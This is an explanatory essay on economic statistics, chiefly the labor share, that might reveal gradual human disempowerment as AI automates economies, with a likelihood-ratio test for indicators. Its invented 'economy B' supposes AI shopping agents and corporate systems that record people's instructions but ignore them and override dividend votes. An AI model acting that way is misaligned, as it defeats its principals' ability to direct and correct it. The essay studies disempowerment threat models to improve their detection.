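# Economic indicators for tracking human influence as AI automates the economy

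## What the indicators are meant to detect, and how to test them

Economic indicators of human influence are statistics that could show whether people still steer an economy as AI systems take over more of its work and decisions. Human influence here means the degree to which what people want determines what an economy produces and who receives it. A lasting loss of that influence is disempowerment. Some candidate indicators, such as workers' share of national income, have a long history. Others are little more than proposals, such as the share of spending that goes to products an AI system picked.

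Much of the interest in these indicators goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025), which argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. If so, there may never be a day when control changes hands, and noticing in time requires watching slow-moving data. But AI that works exactly as its buyers hope also changes this data, because output rises, firms need fewer hours of work, and people hand chores to software. An indicator is useful only to the extent that its values differ between the two cases.

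### Output, income and productivity

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services a country produces, minus the value of the inputs that went into them. Suppose a miller sells flour to a baker for $4 and the baker sells the bread for $10. GDP is $10, because the price of the bread already includes the flour. Statisticians can reach that figure by three routes, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) sets out in a short guide:

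- Spending: add what people, businesses and government buy, plus exports, minus imports. Here the bread buyers spend $10.
- Production: add what each business contributes beyond its inputs. The miller contributes $4 and the baker $6.
- Income: add what everyone earns from production. If the miller pays $3 in wages and keeps $1, while the baker pays $3 and keeps $3, workers earn $6 and owners earn $4.

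The FRED Blog's *Three ways to measure the US economy* explains that the three totals agree in principle. Each supports different indicators. Labor's share comes from the income side, household consumption from the spending side, and any estimate of AI's share of output from the production side.

Labor income is what people receive for work, including benefits. Capital income goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and other assets. Dividing each by total income gives the labor share and the capital share, which are 60% and 40% in the bread economy.

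These accounts have no separate category for AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook page *Office of Productivity and Technology* lists software and research as capital assets, along with equipment, structures, inventories and land. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers is therefore using capital, and whatever the system earns counts as income of the company's owners, even if an employee did the same work a year earlier. When a firm replaces paid work with AI, income tends to shift from labor to capital in the accounts, whether or not the people involved have any less influence.

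Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau's list of reasons why it can rise includes better technology, more skilled workers, better management, larger scale, and more machines or materials per worker. Its accounting splits growth in output per hour roughly as follows:

growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital share × growth in capital per hour) + (labor share × growth in the skill mix of workers)

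Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that measured inputs do not explain. In an invented example, if total factor productivity grows by 1%, capital per hour grows by 3%, the capital share is 40% and the skill mix does not change, output per hour grows by 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2%. This calculation does not depend on who chose what to produce, or for whom. Actual output per hour in US business outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth could have occurred whether people were fully in charge or hardly in charge at all.

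We use "ordinary productivity growth" to mean the benign case, in which output per hour of work rises and people still decide what to make and for whom.

### Why economies have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the US economy, where consumer spending is roughly 70% of GDP and payments for labor are roughly 60%. People therefore account for most of the demand and much of the supply. Such an economy tends to produce things people want, even though nobody designed it to. In the paper's example, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas act mostly out of self-interest, and a customer in a rich country can count on getting a cup of coffee. The customer can pay for it mainly because they can also do work that somebody else will pay for.

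Part of this steering is deliberate. People boycott companies, go on strike, buy products that fit their values, prefer jobs in some industries over others, and give money away. Kulveit and colleagues regard this explicit steering as the less important part. Most steering is implicit and comes from the everyday purchases and jobs of people who aren't trying to steer anything. Production needs human work, people are paid for that work, and what they buy with their pay helps determine what is worth producing.

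AI could weaken both. A strike has little force if the employer can replace the strikers with AI. An industry that people refuse to work in can use AI instead. A boycott hurts less when the boycotters account for a smaller share of sales. On the implicit side, if AI replaces most human work, wages stop being the main way people get money, and household purchasing power falls unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale.

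People can also lose influence over the economy while their wages hold up, by delegating decisions to AI. Businesses can let AI systems decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use, and consumers can let an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on someone's behalf) do their shopping. A well-paid person whose agent does all the buying may or may not have much say in where the money goes. Indicators that covered only jobs and pay would therefore not cover a good part of the argument.

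Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did not have these effects because each took over a narrow task and left people to do something more complex. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both. The paper gives several reasons why firms would hand over work and decisions even if nobody wanted the overall result. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind competitors that drop it. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers have to pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but AI carries few equivalent costs. Once a task looks likely to go to AI, firms and workers have less reason to invest in human skill at it, which makes the handover more likely.

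None of this requires AI systems to disobey or misunderstand their instructions, or to collude with one another, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. About a year after the paper appeared, one of its co-authors restated its main argument in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*: companies and governments pursue things like quarterly profit or GDP, and they use people for as long as people are the best means to those ends. The co-author also admits to still being confused, as others are, about what the concept means. That is a serious problem for measurement, because a good indicator requires a clear definition of what it measures.

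*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control somewhat more sharply, as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. The definition is collective because no central authority could hold or lose control for all of humanity. Control can then be lost gradually through many local acts of delegation, which are often sensible individually. The word "reset" is useful because people who hand a decision to a machine but can take it back have kept their influence, which a count of delegated decisions would not show.

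Whether wages would fall, and how fast, is less settled than the argument may suggest. The only wage chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows wages rising at first and then collapsing shortly before full automation. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that the chart follows one of several scenarios that the economists Korinek and Suh worked out in 2024. In that scenario, useful tasks can only get so complex, so AI can eventually do all of them. In another, complexity has no limit, and people keep their share of income, at least initially. Since wages rise for some years even in the pessimistic chart, rising pay would not rule out a later collapse.

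### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more than ever, but have less say in what the economy does. They still receive income from assets they own, government transfers or a universal basic income. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

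Rising GDP can mask the relative kind, because a dollar spent on a hospital and a dollar spent on a data center add the same amount to GDP, regardless of whose purposes they serve. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state in which almost all economic activity goes into AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure and running calculations toward goals that mean nothing to any person. GDP could grow quickly throughout. Living standards need not fall either, so the usual warning signs, like unemployment that leads to hardship or falling consumption, might not appear.

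Absolute disempowerment would be harder to overlook. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rises. Producers might stop making resource-intensive goods for people because other customers pay more, and supply chains that people depend on could disappear. According to the paper, these effects would be uneven. Goods that mostly require computation, such as entertainment, could be abundant while food or housing became expensive, so an average price index might look stable for a while.

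*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate kind of catastrophe, one that large numbers of people could survive in comfort. The paper separates two quantities. The first is how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1. The second is the estimated probability that a loss of influence is permanent, which requires that people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it. People might still have formal authority, such as ownership and board votes, after losing effective influence. An indicator can at best measure the first quantity. Whether a loss will last is a forecast, and a low reading in one year does not settle it.

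### Concentration among people, or loss for everyone

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a sympathetic critic, disputes the economic part of the argument. It grants that people may stop earning wages but argues that income would still go to people. AI systems do not draw wages, so all income would be capital income, and people own the capital. If AI systems did earn wages, the ease of making more of them would push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the earnings at more than half and redistribute the money. On this view, a small fraction of people would probably become extremely powerful, which would be a grave problem but a different one from humanity as a whole losing its influence.

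The disagreement is over whether owning an asset still means being able to direct it. Mowshowitz, replying to a similar objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, rejects the assumption that owners will control all AI systems. He argues that many people will let their systems act on their own, because systems that wait for approval lose business to systems that do not. The critic also allows that the paper could be right if AI systems make production and consumption decisions on people's behalf and represent their interests badly, but regards that as a problem of faulty AI. If the systems are trustworthy, the critic argues, handing decisions to them could increase people's effective control, as a good lawyer increases a client's.

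Both sides of the exchange accept that income goes to capital, so an indicator of capital income cannot settle their disagreement. Relevant evidence would show whether owners get what they ask for when they give instructions, and how many people hold enough capital for their instructions to matter.

Matthew Barnett raised another doubt in a comment on Kulveit's online announcement of the paper. Groups have often lost relative power as economies grew. The aristocracy, for example, declined during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. Statistics can't settle whether disempowerment is bad, but Barnett's point is a reason not to treat every fall in relative influence as a harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that any assessment of influence involves value judgments about which forms of it matter and whose interests count.

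### The metrics on the list

Kulveit and colleagues devote a short passage of their paper to measurement. For the economy they propose tracking:

- the labor share of GDP
- the AI share of GDP, as a category distinct from both labor and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make
- the scale of unsupervised spending by AI systems
- the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centric industries

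Only the labor share is a standard official statistic, most recently reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The rest need definitions before anyone can collect them. An AI share of GDP would need a third category in accounts that now divide the proceeds of production between workers and owners. In the measure of corporate decisions, "major" and "primarily" are vague. If an AI system drafts three options and a manager always picks the first, it is unclear who made the decision. "Unsupervised" is also vague, since a monthly spending limit and approval of each purchase are both forms of supervision. A hospital that relies on AI for diagnosis and on nurses for care could go into either group of industries.

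The labor share and the wealth measure track who gets the money, while the measures of corporate decisions and unsupervised spending track who makes the choices. These can change independently. For example, a retired investor may earn no wage but choose every stock personally, and a salaried employee may let software run the household budget.

The main weakness, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, is that many of these systems have no "external reference points" against which to measure how well they serve people. There is no economy that everyone agrees has lost human influence to AI, so nobody can check whether a labor share of 40% or an agent-directed share of 60% indicates such a loss. The paper includes among its open research questions how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie. On the first question, *A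 few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics of AI adoption do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones.

### The discrimination test

The question to put to each indicator is whether it would read differently under disempowerment than under ordinary productivity growth. This can be made exact with a likelihood ratio, a standard tool for weighing evidence. Take a particular reading, say "the labor share falls below 50%". Estimate the probability of seeing it if disempowerment is under way, and the probability of seeing it if growth is ordinary. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the reading should shift anyone's opinion:

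odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reading has a probability of 0.9 under disempowerment and 0.6 under ordinary growth, and that an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that disempowerment is under way. Out of 1,000 economies that fit this description, 100 are disempowered and 900 are growing in the ordinary way. The reading turns up in 90 of the first group and 540 of the second. Of the 630 economies that show it, 90 are disempowered, so the reading raises the observer's estimate only from 10% to about 14%, even though it appears in 90% of disempowered economies.

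The result is weak because the reading has a probability of 0.6 under ordinary growth. If that probability were only 0.1, the reading would turn up in 90 economies of each kind, and the observer's estimate would rise from 10% to 50%. A high detection rate is easy to get and proves little, because a statistic that nearly always moves when AI spreads will also move when AI spreads harmlessly.

Not seeing the indicator is also evidence. In the first version of the example, 10 disempowered economies and 360 ordinary ones do not show it, so an observer who doesn't find it should lower the estimated probability of disempowerment from 10% to just under 3%. The absence of an indicator like this is stronger evidence against disempowerment than its presence is for it.

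The strength of the evidence depends on the threshold. A labor share below 20% would be far more surprising under ordinary growth than one below 50%. If we assign it a probability of 0.5 under disempowerment and 0.02 under ordinary growth, again invented numbers, a 10% prior probability of disempowerment rises to about 74%. But a reading that extreme would probably come late, when people may have fewer means left to reverse the change. Analysts therefore have to weigh certainty against time to act, and they should choose the threshold before the data come in, because afterwards they can always find one that the data have crossed.

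The test has two limitations. The arithmetic above allows for only two possibilities, but a real economy might also be in a recession, or wealth might be concentrating among a few people who still steer the economy effectively. The second, more serious limitation is that there are no reference economies, so the probabilities have to be estimated from economic models and past episodes of automation. Some of this material helps with the probabilities under ordinary growth. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), for instance, shows that under competitive conditions more automation can lower the labor share and raise average wages at once, which is a reason to put the probability of a falling labor share under ordinary growth fairly high. The probabilities under disempowerment rest on argument alone. Even a precise likelihood ratio is therefore an informed guess in this field, and its main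 use is to make people state both probabilities when they might otherwise have thought about only one.

### Two invented economies

This example applies the test to two invented economies. To keep the accounts simple, it leaves out taxes, government and foreign trade, and holds prices, population and hours of work constant. Both economies start from the same position, with pay and consumption close to the US proportions that Kulveit and colleagues give. Then AI spreads, and output doubles in both.

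| | Both, at the start | Economy A, later | Economy B, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Pay for work | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Spending that AI agents place | – | 60% | 60% |
| Owners of assets, on paper | the same people | the same people | the same people |
| Household consumption | 70 | 140 | 80 |
| All other uses of output | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| People's instructions and reversals | take effect | take effect | do not take effect |

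In economy A, when a household tells its agent to stop buying from a supplier, the agent stops. Shareholders who want a larger dividend vote for one and receive it. A town that regrets letting an AI system set its bus timetable can go back to setting it itself. The agents direct most of the spending, but they spend on what people want, and household consumption doubles along with output.

In economy B, the same people hold the same shares and give the same kinds of instruction. The agent records the household's request but keeps buying much as before. The dividend vote passes, but the company's systems generate reasons to reinvest the money. Households get 10 of the 100 units of added output. Of the new total, the 120 units that households do not consume go to AI operations: computing centers, power supply and the businesses that serve them.

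B is a case of relative disempowerment. Households there consume 80, up from 70 before AI arrived, so they are about 14% better off, and a survey of living standards would find an improvement. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI operations later bid away the land and energy that this consumption depends on.

GDP is 200 and output per hour has doubled in both economies, so neither statistic distinguishes A from B. Household consumption does differ, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the people of A could decide to consume 80 and invest the other 120 for their grandchildren. The spending accounts would then match those of B line for line. Unlike the people of B, though, the people of A would have chosen this split and could reverse it the following year.

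If an indicator takes the same value in A and B, it cannot detect at least one way of losing influence. An indicator that takes different values passes this test but could still fail elsewhere, because the example contains only one kind of disempowerment and one kind of growth, and real economies could produce many others.

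## The labor share of income: how it is measured and what it shows

For much of the twentieth century, economists treated the labor share as close to constant. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor included its stability in a short list of facts about growth, and many growth models still assume it. If a statistic had held steady through decades of mechanization, a large and lasting change in it would be a useful warning that something unusual had happened. The US labor share has now had a large and lasting fall, but the fall began around 2000, long before AI could do much paid work, and its size depends on what statisticians count as income and whom they count as a worker.

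### How the official US series works

The figure in most headlines comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release that covers US business outside farming. The Bureau (BLS for short) builds it in four steps:

1. Add up what employers pay for work: wages and salaries, benefits and employers' payroll taxes.
2. Subtract the pay of people who work for government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms.
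3. Add an estimate for the self-employed. They don't receive a wage, so the BLS assumes that an hour of their work earns as much as an hour of an employee's work in the same sector.
4. Divide by the dollar value of the sector's output, which is GDP minus the output of the groups left out in step 2. In 2025 this came to about 76% of GDP.

Suppose employees work 900 hours at $40 an hour, the self-employed work 100 hours, and output is worth $75,000. Employees earn $36,000. The BLS method credits the self-employed with $4,000, at the same hourly rate, so the labor share is 40,000 ÷ 75,000, or about 53%. If the self-employed took home $7,000, the method counts the other $3,000 as income from capital, whether it came from their premises and tools or from unusual skill.

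### Pay, prices and productivity

The same share also follows from two other statistics in the release. Unit labor cost is what producers pay for the work in one unit of output, or hourly pay divided by output per hour. Dividing that by the price of a unit of output gives the labor share:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price × output) = unit labor cost ÷ output price

In terms of growth rates:

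change in labor share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output prices − growth in output per hour

The labor share therefore falls whenever hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what workers produce, grows more slowly than productivity, even if pay is rising.

In the third quarter of 2026, a typical case, productivity rose by 3.6% and unit labor costs fell by 0.7%, both at annual rates, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). These figures imply that hourly pay rose by about 2.9%. The labor share fell at an annual rate of about 2.7%, which implies that output prices rose by about 2.0%. Hourly pay therefore grew by roughly 0.9% relative to prices, about a quarter as fast as output per hour.

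In the second quarter, by contrast, productivity grew only 1.4% and hourly pay 2.7%, while output prices rose 7.0%, according to the August release. The labor share fell at an annual rate of about 5%, nearly twice as fast as in the third quarter, mostly because prices rose faster than pay. A burst of inflation can therefore lower the labor share, as a wave of automation can, and more sharply.

### The record since 1947

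The labor share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. By the third quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 53.8%, which Fortune (2026) reported as the lowest since the series began in 1947. It then fell to new record lows of 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second.

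The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series gives a third-quarter index of 93.7, where the 2017 share equals 100. The August release implies a 2017 share of about 56.6%, so the third-quarter share was probably about 53.0%. The share fell again, from about 53.4% in the second quarter on the same calculation. Both estimates assume that the 2017 level has not changed. The second-quarter figure was 52.8% before the BLS revised it upward, so comparing the third quarter with the unrevised figure would wrongly suggest a small recovery.

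Revisions of this size are common. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which the BLS later lowered to 53.7%. Anyone who sets an alarm at a threshold such as 53% should expect a first estimate to cross it and be revised back a few months later.

A second official measure, employee compensation across the whole economy, is lower. It was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, if this continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The measure is raised by including government employees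 and lowered by counting none of the income of the self-employed as pay.

Labor's share has also fallen outside the United States. In a 2014 study of corporations around the world, the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that it had fallen by about five percentage points since the early 1980s, with downward trends in 42 of the 59 countries that had enough data. The International Labour Organization, which also counts the self-employed, estimated in 2024 that the global share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, much less than the US share fell over a similar period.

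### Gross or net income

DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, argue that the talk of record lows is misleading. Writing for the Tax Foundation, a US research group, they divide up each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026:

| | Cents per dollar of gross income | Share of net income |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | 50.4 | 68.3% |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 | 22.6% |
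| Income of proprietorships and partnerships | 6.7 | 9.1% |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 | left out |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 | left out |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 | left out |

Depreciation is the cost of replacing buildings, equipment and software as they wear out. It never reaches "a paycheck or a brokerage account", as DiSalvo and York put it, and the taxes go to government. Commentators who read the BLS series as a split between workers and owners are in effect counting both as owners' income. By that measure, a new tariff raises capital's share even though no owner receives the revenue.

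After subtracting depreciation and taxes, about $23.7 trillion of the $32.2 trillion is left, and employees receive 68.3% of it. Their share was about 69% in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s. DiSalvo and York conclude that labor's share rose and then fell back over the postwar period and is now within its historical range.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The BLS figure is the share of the value of business output that pays for work. The Tax Foundation figure is the share of private income, after subtracting replacement costs and some taxes, that goes to employees. DiSalvo and York are right that capital does not receive half of income by the second measure.

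DiSalvo and York's claim that labor's share has returned to about where it began is less convincing, because it depends on leaving the self-employed out of labor's share. In the late 1940s, when there were many more farmers, proprietors received about 18% of net income and about 13% clearly went to capital. Today the figures are 9.1% and 22.6%. If all proprietors' income is pay for work, labor's share of net income fell from about 87% to about 77%. If half of it is, the share fell from about 78% to 73%. Labor's share ends up about where it began only if none of proprietors' income is pay for work, and DiSalvo and York themselves say recent research suggests this income is mostly labor income.

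They also count profits after corporate income tax but wages before personal income tax. Adding the corporate tax back to capital's income would lower the 68.3% to about 66%. It would also lower the figures for earlier decades, so it affects the level more than the comparison across decades.

Karabarbounis's survey *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), which predates this year's argument, documents a continuing decline in the labor share in the United States, in other countries and in a range of industries. It finds that by 2022 the US share was at its lowest since the Great Depression. The BLS series is therefore not the only evidence of the decline, though the size of the decline varies with the definition used.

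The net labor share, which leaves out depreciation, makes sense for studying who is getting richer, but less sense for studying human influence, where the question is what an economy produces and for whom. Computers wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so an economy that fills up with data centers has to spend more of its output on replacements. If depreciation rises from 15 to 25 out of an output of 100 and pay falls from 55 to 48.5, the gross labor share drops from 55% to 48.5%, but the net share stays at 64.7%. The net figure leaves out the growing part of output that only keeps machines running, and an economy where that part keeps growing is moving close to the end state that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

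### The self-employed, and owners who relabel their pay

The BLS assumption about the self-employed mattered less when most of them earned about as much as employees. It works badly for a law partner who makes five times the average wage, because the method counts one-fifth of that income as pay and the rest as a return on capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that the BLS method assigned less than a fifth of proprietors' income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. Economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin had already found this increase in 2013, and attributed to it about a third of the decline in the official labor share up to then.

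The measured labor share also depends on how owner-managers of incorporated businesses pay themselves. An owner-manager who used to draw a salary of $200,000 can take $100,000 as salary and $100,000 as profit instead. The accounts then record half of the income as capital income, even though the work and the total income are the same. US tax law has given many owners a reason to do this since the 1980s. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that changes of this kind explain about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017.

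These corrections are large, but they don't remove the decline. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that a downward trend remains after adjusting for such changes, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

The August BLS release provides another check because it reports nonfinancial corporations separately. They produce about 51% of GDP and have no self-employed proprietors whose labor income must be estimated. Their labor share, calculated by dividing unit labor costs by output prices, fell by 4.9% (not percentage points) between 2017 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 5.1% for all nonfarm business. The estimate for the self-employed can therefore explain very little of this decline, even if it explained more of earlier ones. Owners relabeling their salaries as profits could still account for some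 of the recent decline.

### Missing sectors and mismatched accounts

The BLS series also leaves out government and nonprofits, which make up roughly 15% of the economy. Most of what they produce is people's work, so including them would raise the share. If their labor share were 80%, an invented but plausible number, adding them to a business sector at 53% would give about 57%. The series also omits the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which involves almost no paid work. Housing and other household output make up most of the other 8% or so of GDP that the series omits, and adding that 8% too would bring the total back down to about 53%. With these numbers the omissions cancel, but they would not in every country or decade.

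A smaller problem is that the BLS takes pay from the income side of the national accounts and output from the production side. The two sides' totals differ because they come from different surveys and tax records. If measured output were 2% above measured income, a labor share that was really 53% would appear as 52%. That one-point error would be as large as the decline over the past year. Measures that use gross domestic income throughout, like the 49.6% figure and the Tax Foundation's, avoid this problem.

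### What happens to the rest of the income

In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, raises a different objection, arguing that income that does not go to wages does not necessarily go to shareholders. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%. Rental income, much of which the accounts credit to people who live in their own homes, grew by 92%, and taxes on production and imports by 87%.

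After-tax corporate profits grew by 113%, much faster than wages. But the dividends and interest businesses paid out grew by only 52%, while the profits companies kept grew by 168%. Long welcomes this because companies can use retained profits for investment and research.

The growth rates show that not every dollar missing from wages became a dividend. Still, retained profits belong to shareholders, who can benefit through a higher share price. Retained profits also matter for human influence in a way that Long's article does not consider, because the company's management decides how to use them, whereas households decide how to use dividends. This has long been ordinary business practice, and shareholders can usually object. If their objections stopped working, as in the invented economy B, a rising share of retained profits would be part of the problem. The labor share does not distinguish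 retained profits from dividends, and it does not show who ultimately owns the profits.

### What the timing implies

Most of the decline came before generative AI. The labor share fell by about 11 percentage points, from 63.9% in early 2000 to about 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Based on the figures in the August release, about two-thirds of this decline had happened by 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, and more than four-fifths by the beginning of 2024. The 2000 figure comes from an older publication, so later revisions may have changed these proportions a little. DiSalvo and York find a similar pattern in capital's share of net income, which rose most in 2020 and 2021.

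So AI cannot have caused most of the decline. Between 2000 and 2017, the share fell by about seven points in an economy where people ran the companies and made the purchases. This is direct evidence that the labor share can fall a long way without AI taking influence from anyone. Under the discrimination test, a further fall of the same kind should therefore barely change an observer's estimate of whether disempowerment is under way.

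A change in the pace of decline might be more informative. The share fell by about 0.4 points a year between 2000 and 2017, and by about 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Barr also described the past year's decline as particularly steep. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity would probably be growing unusually fast, but in the August release, output per hour rose by 2.2% over the year to the second quarter, against an average of 2.1% since 1947. For decades, the labor share stayed stable with productivity growing at that rate, because pay kept up. Over the latest year, hourly pay rose by 3.7% and output prices by 4.9%, so the labor share would have fallen even if productivity had not grown. Rising prices seem to explain the recent acceleration at least as well as AI does, though one year is a short period, and AI may be holding down pay in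 some occupations before it measurably raises productivity.

### The reading in the two invented economies

In both invented economies, pay ends up at 90 out of an output of 200, so the labor share falls from 60% to 45%, a larger fall than any in the US record. The labor share fails the discrimination test because an observer could not tell from it alone whether people's instructions still took effect (economy A) or not (economy B).

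Switching to net income could make the measure more misleading. Much of B's output goes into computing centers, which wear out quickly, so B would probably have more depreciation than A. If depreciation takes 30 units in A and 60 in B, labor's share of net income is 90 ÷ 170, or 53%, in A and 90 ÷ 140, or 64%, in B. Labor's share would then be higher in B, the economy where people had lost their influence.

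## Why the labor share falls, and whether workers lose when it does

A falling labor share sounds like bad news for workers, but their pay also depends on how much an hour of work produces:

hourly pay = labor share × output per hour

Suppose an hour of work produces $80 of output and the labor share is 60%, which makes hourly pay $48. If output per hour rises to $100 and the share falls to 54%, pay rises to $54. Workers would earn less per hour than before only if the share fell below 48%.

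The US labor share has fallen by 11 points, or about 17%, since early 2000. Pay still rose relative to the prices of what workers produce, because output per hour grew considerably faster than the roughly 0.7% a year needed to offset that fall. That threshold is a third of the average growth rate of output per hour since 1947.

This does not settle whether the decline hurt workers. In the example, output per hour might have reached $100 even if the labor share had stayed at 60%. Pay would then have been $60, so the fall in the share cost workers $6 an hour. Or the machines that lowered the share might also have raised output, which would have reached only $85 without them. Pay at a 60% share would then have been $51, so workers gained $3 an hour. The accounts record only what happened, so economists need a model to say which case applies.

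### The share that maximizes pay

The economist David Autor and the independent researcher B.N. Kausik argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that US workers gained. They support this with a theorem and an estimate, and the theorem is much stronger.

The theorem concerns a menu of production methods, from labor-intensive ones with a high labor share to automated ones with a low share. It assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Output per hour then depends only on the method and the amount of capital per hour of work. A method with a higher labor share gives workers a larger part of output, but it may also produce less. Pay is highest at the point where a 1% higher labor share would reduce output by 1%. For a given menu, that point depends only on capital per hour of work.

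Automation that lowers the labor share raises pay if the share is above that point, but lowers pay along with the share if it is already below. The theorem alone does not show which side of that point any country is on.

Autor and Kausik fit a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995. They conclude that the labor share is above the level that would maximize pay in all twelve countries. In the US, a 1% fall in the share (not one percentage point) goes with about 2.4% higher pay. The US share fell by about 0.1% a year, so the decline added roughly 0.24% a year to pay. They estimate that this was about 16% of all real wage growth. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly on average, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

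A problem with these estimates is that they depend on the units used to measure capital. The formula for the effect on pay contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes when the same capital is counted in cents or in thousands of dollars. With a labor share of 63%, the published 2.4% corresponds to about $165 of capital per hour. If the same capital is counted in cents, the formula implies that a 1% fall in the share raises pay by 5.8%. In hundreds of dollars, the same fall lowers pay by 0.7%, and in thousands of dollars by 2.1%.

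This happens because the fitted function makes every method on the menu equally productive when capital per hour of work equals one unit. If the unit is a dollar, automated methods overtake labor-intensive ones once capital exceeds $1 per hour, so at $165 they are far ahead. If the unit is $1,000, they overtake only above $1,000 per hour, so at $165 they are still behind. The regression has no term for estimating this crossing point from the data. Re-estimating it in the new units would change the other coefficient, but with capital in hundreds or thousands of dollars, the effect would not become positive again for any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 1.5, the range Autor and Kausik quote from earlier studies.

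The sign of the US estimate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, and the 16% figure has the same problem. The narrow margin of error around 2.4 does not account for this. The theorem still holds, so it remains possible that a falling labor share raises pay, but how often this happens in practice is unknown.

Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, in which the labor share falls because of new products, new methods or more capital. If it falls because firms use market power to keep more of the income, they expect pay to fall, with no gain in output to offset it.

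### How easily AI replaces labor

A different model avoids the units problem because its results depend on shares of income, which have no units. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace labor with capital when relative costs change. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* illustrates a low elasticity with hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and hands, which gain value when there are plenty of hammers. When the elasticity is above one, machines can do enough of people's work that adding more machines lowers labor's share.

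*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In the model, more AI lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above 1, but it lowers pay only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the weight of physical capital in production. With α at 0.33, the threshold for pay is about 3, so at elasticities between 1 and about 3, more AI lowers the labor share but raises pay.

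In Yango's main example the elasticity is 2. Ten percent more AI capital then raises output by 1.4% and pay by 0.35%, and it lowers the labor share by 1%. If we keep AI's share of income the same and change only the elasticity, output still grows by 1.4%, but the effects on workers differ:

- At an elasticity of 0.5, pay rises by 3.4% and the labor share rises by 2.1%.
- At an elasticity of 5, pay falls by 0.3% and the labor share falls by 1.6%.

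The labor share falls at both 2 and 5, but workers gain in one case and lose in the other. The calculation holds physical capital and hours of work fixed, so it covers only the immediate effect.

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI well. Most of the estimates Yango cites for capital in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. If AI behaved like older capital, this model would therefore predict a rising labor share. *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) also separates the labor share from pay. In that model, the labor share depends mainly on the amount of capital relative to labor, while pay responds to the stock of knowledge.

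### Average pay and the pay of particular workers

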